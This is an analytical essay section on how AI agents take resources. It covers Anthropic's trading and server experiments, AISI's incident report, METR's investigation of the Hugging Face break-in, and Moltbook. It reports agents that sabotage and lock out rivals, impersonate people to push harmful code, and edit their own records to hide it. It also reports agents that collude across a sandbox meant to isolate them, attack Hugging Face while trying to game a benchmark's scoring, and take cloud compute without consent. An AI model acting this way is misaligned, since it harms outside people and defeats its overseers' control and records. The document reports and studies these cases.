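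Trade produces no new goods, but it can leave people better off by moving goods to those who want them more. The agents' trades didn't always do this. For example, one agent bought a snowboard identical to the one its user already owned.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market, but nobody carried out the deals made in them. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

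| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 compared with 4.06 |

The average item sold for about $20, so a buyer or seller with the weaker model lost roughly an eighth of the price. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap is more than twice the $2.45 in the table, probably because the two groups of deals involved different goods.

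These losses don't count as taking, because both agents agreed to every deal. But the employees with Haiku didn't know they had the weaker model, and they didn't notice the effect, so they had no reason to complain or change agents. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

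Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction. But in several simulated towns, a persona that encouraged conflict seemed to have a large effect. A haggling agent may be less able to act on such a persona because the other side can refuse the deal.

The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), reached a similar conclusion with a book exchange across six offices. Researchers reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The agents traded well but had too little information about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

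None of these agents was trading for its own survival. One agent in Project Deal did buy something for itself, offering $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, but it was following a participant's instruction that allowed it a gift under $5.

Anthropic says it didn't make the Project Deal market especially competitive or adversarial. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace explores a harsher setting, though only in simulation. Its business agents could manipulate the agents that shopped for customers. A sale won by deception is closer to taking than a hard bargain is, since the customer's agent might have refused if it had known the truth.

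People sometimes take from agents. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees persuaded an agent running a small office shop to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes a similar shop at the Wall Street Journal, where journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. The customers acted openly and the agents agreed, but the goods didn't belong to the agents, whereas in most simulated economies an agent that gives something away bears the loss itself.

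### Three agents and one server

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers put three agents with incompatible goals on the same computer system. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, but only one version could run on the live server. At first, none knew about the others. When their work kept disappearing, they concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose.

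According to Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), the agents began fighting within four hours of noticing one another. They sabotaged each other's versions and eventually locked rivals out of the system. The rivals lost work, and all three agents lost the time they spent attacking and defending.

This case is the closest real counterpart to the basic production-appropriation model. The agents used the same language model and had similar access, so they were about equally strong. The server could run only one version, so p₁ in the contest success function would be the chance of winning the whole prize.

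The agents sought nothing for themselves beyond completing the assigned task. 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, quotes the reasoning of an agent that ran on Claude Mythos Preview. The agent recognised that shutting out the others would be aggressive and might harm real colleagues, but it expected that otherwise all three would keep overwriting one another until the server was useless. As on the survival grid, self-protection can lead even a reluctant agent to attack.

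The fights ended in four ways: one agent shut out the others, its rivals gave up, the agents agreed a truce, or the conflict gradually stopped. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The agents removed their sabotage, apologised in writing and asked a human to decide. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had acted honestly and it had behaved badly. Some groups settled the dispute with a tournament, which still leaves losers but can waste less work than continued sabotage.

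Disarmament is unstable under the ratio form of the contest success function. This many truces do not necessarily contradict the model, because the agents had an option that it leaves out. They could hand the dispute to someone with authority over the server. They could also stop fighting without starving, whereas a truce on the survival grid would have left both agents without food.

### A failed attempt on an open-source project

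The agents in Anthropic's experiment fought one another, but in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents helped one another and acted against outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

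In the most serious case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It posed as several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. When others challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though the attempt took up the time of people who had no part in the test.

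The agent's false identities hid who was responsible. AISI's security team noticed unusual data traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. By then, one agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents had found and reused its accounts.

AISI concludes that the agents acted to complete their task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the permitted scope. In the one-turn rule, this belief lowers w, the value of the permitted alternative, to zero. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, an empty battery had a similar effect on the agents that tapped a forbidden power grid. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so a low w can't fully explain their behavior.

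AISI's evidence is also mixed on how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. If an agent thought the maintainer was part of the test, its behaviour shows little about how reluctant it is to harm someone it believes to be real.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Earlier that month, OpenAI had tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, intending to keep them isolated from one another. OpenAI invited METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

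The agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark scored them. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out the answers but believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. They hoped to find information about this check on Hugging Face. As far as METR understands, OpenAI never used such a check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

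The break-in therefore had no prize, at least toward a passing score. In the one-turn rule, V was positive only in the agents' beliefs. Estimating their reluctance, κ, from the true V would give a negative number, as if the agents valued attacking for its own sake.

METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

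Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. One coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. These agents had little to lose by helping others, whereas a shortage of energy on the survival grid gave agents a reason to rob a neighbour. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to METR's Ajeya Cotra, agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers.

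Besides affecting Hugging Face, agents reached the internet through computing capacity that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company. They took this capacity without consent but used it for the shared project. The full cost of the incident is hard to establish, but METR's six-day investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free.

The attack slowed on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of every central coordinator that METR had identified. METR doesn't know why they ended. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day. According to the blog post *seven hundred ais hacked hugging face for nothing* (2026), Hugging Face publicly acknowledged the intrusion on 16 July, and the public learned who was behind it five days later, on 21 July, when OpenAI said that the agents were its own.

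METR's account relies on AI agents to read much of the evidence, and METR describes these agents as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also altered some of the records. METR found clear signs of alteration in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all in what seemed to be small tests, but larger changes might have been harder to spot. Simulated towns usually avoid the problem of altered records because the simulation program keeps the log.

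### Moltbook's open population

Moltbook, a social network for agents, offers a much larger population to study. People can post only through an AI assistant. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from nine days around its launch in early 2026.

They conclude that the agents spontaneously developed governments and economies. The evidence is a keyword search that found 99,379 mentions related to the economy, but posts about money don't show that anyone produced or exchanged anything. Interactions were also mostly one-way, and only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted had replied to each other.

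It is also unclear how many of the agents acted on their own. Activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which Zhang and colleagues read as indirect evidence that people were running most agents interactively. The median post received its first comment within 16 seconds, so software probably wrote many of the replies without a person approving each one. The two findings are compatible if people started their agents during the day and then left them running.

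Some of the agents were probably copies controlled by the same operator. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts and similar names, among 13.7% of them. The largest operation posted the same message about creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times under 136 names. If one person ran it, the posts reflect that person's aims more than the willingness of 136 agents to trade or take.

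The clearest opportunity for taking came from leaked passwords and access keys. A scan found 572 pieces of text that looked like access keys, but it didn't establish whether they worked or whether anyone used them. Zhang and colleagues also counted thousands of attempts to manipulate other agents. Agents complied in about 4.9% of responses to attacks and were defensive in 7.5%. A compliant reply doesn't prove that the agent handed anything over, so the victims' losses are unknown. A thief would also be hard to identify because so many names were under common control.

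### Where the sandboxes match

The table compares common conditions in the simulations with the four best-documented cases.

| Condition | Project Deal | Anthropic's server experiment | AISI's test | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent needs the resource to keep running | No | No | No | No |
| Permitted work seems to lead nowhere | No | Yes, while rivals interfere | In some runs | For many agents |
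| Loser knows who is responsible | Loss unnoticed | Partly | Not at first | Not at first |
| Sides are equally strong | In two of four markets | Roughly | No | No |
| Loser is also an agent | No, a person it represents | Yes | No | No |

Of the conditions in the simulations, hunger has the weakest match in these cases, where no agent had to obtain food, money or energy to avoid being shut down. Masumori's OpenLife agents come closer because they have to earn their running costs in the open world. Financial losses may also put pressure on an agent told to make money. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated businesses run by agents and found that losses could change which tools the agents chose and how often, sometimes shifting them towards harmful ones. That study is also a simulation, but a business losing money is a far more ordinary situation than two agents starving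 on a grid.

In both the simulations and the incidents, some agents turned to forbidden actions when the permitted route seemed useless. An agent stuck on an impossible task can have as low a w as one on a map with no food. A sandbox could reproduce this without hunger by giving agents jobs that some of them cannot complete.

The July incidents also lacked the visible theft of Emergence World, where victims and bystanders could see who had robbed whom. The people affected in July had to find out who or what they were dealing with. This makes it difficult to retaliate or to avoid known cheats, and avoiding known cheats kept Ng and Shen's market profitable. The agents were stopped mostly by refusal and shutdown. The maintainer rejected the code, AISI ended its runs and Hugging Face cut off access. Refusal also prevented crimes in CoordX World that punishment did not prevent.

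It is realistic to assume equal strength when copies of one model compete, as they did for Anthropic's server, but not in a market where some people have stronger models or when hundreds of agents attack one company. However, the larger side doesn't always control the outcome. The agent in AISI's test could invent more supporters, but the maintainer still had the final say over the code.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that one party runs all the agents in a simulated town, along with the engine that enforces the rules. Agents outside simulations may work for organisations that don't trust one another and have no engine they all accept. They can also harm people outside the system. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, classify agent economies partly by how permeable they are to the human economy. A credit stolen in Emergence World buys nothing outside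 the town. Project Deal was permeable by design, since its agents traded people's belongings. OpenAI's test was supposed to be sealed off, but it wasn't, and some of the harm fell on Hugging Face.

Multi-agent incidents also differ in who is doing the taking. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes the OpenAI and open-source cases alongside one in which a hacking group divided its work among agents to get around their safeguards. In that case the goal came from the hackers, and an agent's share of the work might look harmless on its own, so taking part wouldn't necessarily show that the agent had little reluctance to take.

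### Incidents without a denominator

These incidents can't be used to calculate a general rate of taking, because nobody has counted how many times agents working on real systems could have taken something, including the times they didn't.

In the Hugging Face case, the share of agents that joined the attack depends heavily on which agents are counted. Over 90% of the agents that METR counted as already active on the board joined, but the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of all the agents in the test, if OpenAI launched at least 20,000. Most of the others never found the board, so their inaction is not evidence of restraint.

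AISI's test does give a rate, but only for one unusual challenge. Agents overstepped in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and in 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These runs weren't fully independent, because some agents reused what others had left behind. Most of the overstepping actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, so its count could rise even if its agents' behaviour does not change.
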